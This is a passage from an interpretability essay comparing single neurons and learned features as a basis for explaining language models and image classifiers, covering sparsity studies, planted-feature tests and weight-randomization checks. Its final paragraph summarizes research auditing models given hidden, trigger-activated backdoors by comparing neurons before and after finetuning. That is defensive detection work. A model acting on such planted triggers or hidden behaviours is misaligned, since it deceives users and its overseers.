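Most of the recent work in favour of single neurons concerns language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders learn. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers kept only the most active neurons on each piece of text and set the others to zero. In one large model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%.

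A reply in late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested how far this result extends. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed went up, and was about 20 times higher in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. Whether neurons become a simpler description as models grow therefore depends on whether one counts the share or the number, and the number is what would matter to a person who has to read the list of neurons.

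Anthropic researchers have since moved closer to the neuron view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded both to a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output was the same for both, since it promoted the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

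This suggests a different reading of the channel that responds to both beds and curtains. Its responses are mixed, but its effect on the output is consistent because either object makes it add evidence for "bedroom". That would make the channel's role easier to describe, but it wouldn't show whether a particular photograph got its label from the bed or the curtains. Explaining a decision requires describing both what the channel responded to and how it affected the output.

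The 1% figure may not carry over to image classifiers. A neuron in a language model produces one number for each word or part of a word, whereas a channel produces a grid of numbers for each image. The bed can activate one part of the grid while the curtains activate another, and global average pooling then averages the two together. An image channel could therefore respond to two unrelated things in the same photograph far more often than a language model's neuron responds to two in the same word. A researcher could test this by examining each grid position separately before pooling.

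Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A single neuron can therefore be easy to interpret even if the model can get the fact right without it.

### Tests with a known answer

The most convincing check would be to plant a feature in the training images, so that the experimenter knows what the network has to use. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) does this with computer-generated flowers. In one set of images, the six classes differ only in the colour of one fixed part of the flower. In another, each of twelve classes has its own combination of a part and a colour. For every image, a mask marks the region that determines the class.

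The method of Oramas and colleagues selects filters for each class by recording the strength of every channel on the training images and finding a weighted sum of these strengths that predicts the class. The total size of the weights is limited so that most are zero. For a new image, the method takes the selected filters that contribute most to the sum and draws a heatmap for each. Oramas and colleagues then measured how much the heatmaps overlapped the masks. The selected filters highlighted the planted regions, and the average overlap was higher than for the existing heatmap methods they tested.

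This is good evidence that channel selection can lead back to a planted feature, but the test evaluates the heatmaps, not the ranking. Because the selection depends on which channels predict the label, it could also include a channel that follows the petal's colour but that later layers ignore. Oramas and colleagues removed the selected filters from networks trained on other images, including handwritten digits, cats and fashion photographs, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random filters. Removing the selected filters from the network trained on the flowers would have tested whether it needs the channels that highlight the planted part.

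A planted shortcut would allow a stricter test. Suppose a researcher adds a small red square to most of the bedroom photographs in the training set and, after training, pastes the square onto photographs of kitchens. If the network now classifies many of them as bedrooms, it uses the square. The researcher then ranks channels by their contribution to the "bedroom" margin on these kitchens and removes the top few. If the ranking is successful, removing them should restore the answer "kitchen" while leaving the network able to recognise bedrooms without a square. Removing random channels of similar strength from the same layer should have much less effect. The test would also show whether the top channels respond to both squares and beds, because removing such channels would make the network worse at recognising ordinary bedrooms.

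Another check with a known answer requires no new images. Randomizing a network's weights destroys what it has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which many heatmaps stayed nearly the same after the experimenters randomized all the network's weights. Some heatmaps closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

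The same check rules out some channel scores without an experiment. Mean activation and the norm of a filter's weights in the fifth layer depend only on the first five layers. Randomising every later layer ruins the network's classifications but leaves both rankings unchanged, so neither score can contain information about how the network uses those channels. Gradient scores and measured damage depend on the later layers, so randomising those layers can change them.

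Planted behaviours have also been useful for testing language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models given extra training to instil hidden behaviours, including backdoors activated by a particular trigger. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model from before the extra training helped an auditor find these behaviours. A researcher could make the same comparison, channel by channel, in an image classifier with a planted trigger, provided they still had the version from before the trigger was added.
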